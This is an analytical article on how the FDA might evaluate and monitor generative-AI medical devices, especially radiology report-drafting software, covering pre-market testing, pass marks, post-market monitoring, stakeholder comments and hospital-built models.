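The second part, clinical confirmation, tests the software in conditions closer to clinical practice. The FDA lists five methods: retrospective tests on real patients' data, shadow deployment, sessions with trained actors playing patients, clinicians' judgements of real cases, and prospective studies. In shadow deployment, the software runs during normal work but nobody caring for the patient sees its output. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA may not require a prospective study in every case.

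Shadow deployment is a good test of the text that report-drafting software produces but, like a standalone test, it cannot show whether readers rely too heavily on the drafts. A reader study with errors planted in the drafts would test this, and could count as part of the clinical confirmation. Actors playing patients would be of little use, since the software does not talk to patients.

The manufacturer also needs a pass mark. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a regulatory specialist objects that the FDA has not explained how companies should derive the design requirements that pass marks depend on. The agency suggests comparing open-ended output with the consensus of a panel or with "a median clinician in practice". About half of clinicians do better than the median, so matching it is a low standard for software that works without supervision, though it may be enough for a draft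 that a radiologist checks carefully.

Drafts should almost never contain an invented emergency, so testing for this error takes a very large number of them. If a company reviews n drafts and finds no invented emergency, the upper 95% confidence limit for the true rate is roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 drafts with no such error. The FDA is asking whether independent organisations could maintain test sets or carry out part of the assessment, which would spread the cost of testing and let buyers compare products.

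### Less certainty before sale?

The most contentious idea is to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before sale measures one version at one time and can bankrupt a small company. Its clients would benefit from lower costs before sale, but the point about versions is fair, because the developer of a foundation model may update it even if the device maker has planned no change.

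The FDA is therefore also asking how manufacturers should detect and respond to such updates. One proposal is a voluntary master file, in which the foundation model's developer would give the agency confidential information about training data, known failures and updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission, but would still have to prove that their own product works. A model developer with many other customers may see little reason to take part.

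A hospital can monitor software that drafts reports by comparing each draft with the signed report, but this reveals only the errors that radiologists correct. Suppose 1,000 drafts contain 50 serious errors and radiologists correct 40. If they become less careful and correct only 25, the hospital will record fewer corrections, and the software will seem to have improved. To find the errors they miss, independent radiologists would need to read a random sample of scans without seeing either the draft or the signed report.

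For software that drafts reports, too, monitoring should therefore supplement review before sale, not replace it. Lenz notes that FDA guidance has allowed a similar trade for other devices, but that the agency has been reluctant to use it. She also thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers, which only Congress can grant. A draft Senate bill of October 2026 deals with the FDA's powers, but it would take effect only if Congress passed it.

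British regulators face the same problem. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that in October 2026, American and British officials discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI. Britain's planned staged authorisation resembles the FDA's trade but requires close supervision at first, which makes it safer, provided that somebody measures how well that supervision works.

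### What the commenters want

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. They came from patients, health care providers and companies, as described by Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes as a guide to risk and evidence, but not as a new way of classifying devices. It wants objective criteria with worked examples, and no sudden jump in requirements when a product crosses a line on the grid. Otherwise, it argues, companies will design products around the lines instead of the actual risks. For example, removing one sentence of follow-up advice from the report drafter's output might move the software down a level without making it any less likely to miss a tumour.

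The Chamber also objects to the word "competency" and prefers testing specific tasks. This is the better approach for a drafter, because a doctor who passes an exam can usually handle similar cases that were not on it, but a model may describe pneumonia perfectly and still refer to an earlier scan that never took place. The manufacturer can list the drafter's main tasks, such as finding, locating, measuring and comparing abnormalities, and report the errors in each.

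Groups representing health care providers are more concerned about responsibility. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that they want the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance, because developers are best placed to evaluate their tools. Holding developers responsible is reasonable for the drafts' error rate, which one hospital can hardly measure. But how carefully radiologists check the drafts also depends on how many scans the hospital expects them to read in an hour. If a hospital uses the time saved to raise that number, the developer's test results may no longer apply.

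Industry and radiologists had already disagreed about the law before the 2026 paper. After an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, the device makers' association AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

### Models that hospitals build themselves

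The model in the Northwestern study raises another difficulty because researchers built it inside an academic medical centre, and no outside company was selling it. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has made a proposal for models built in academic hospitals. There is a case for treating these models differently from commercial products, because the hospital knows its scanners and patients, can compare drafts with later diagnoses, and can switch the model off quickly.

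These advantages weaken once other hospitals use the model, since their scanners, patients and reporting habits may differ. A lighter route should therefore cover only the hospital that built and tested the model, as the EU's exemption for in-house devices largely does. It should also require the hospital to publish its error rates, because patients face the same risk from a missed tumour whether a company or a university wrote the software.
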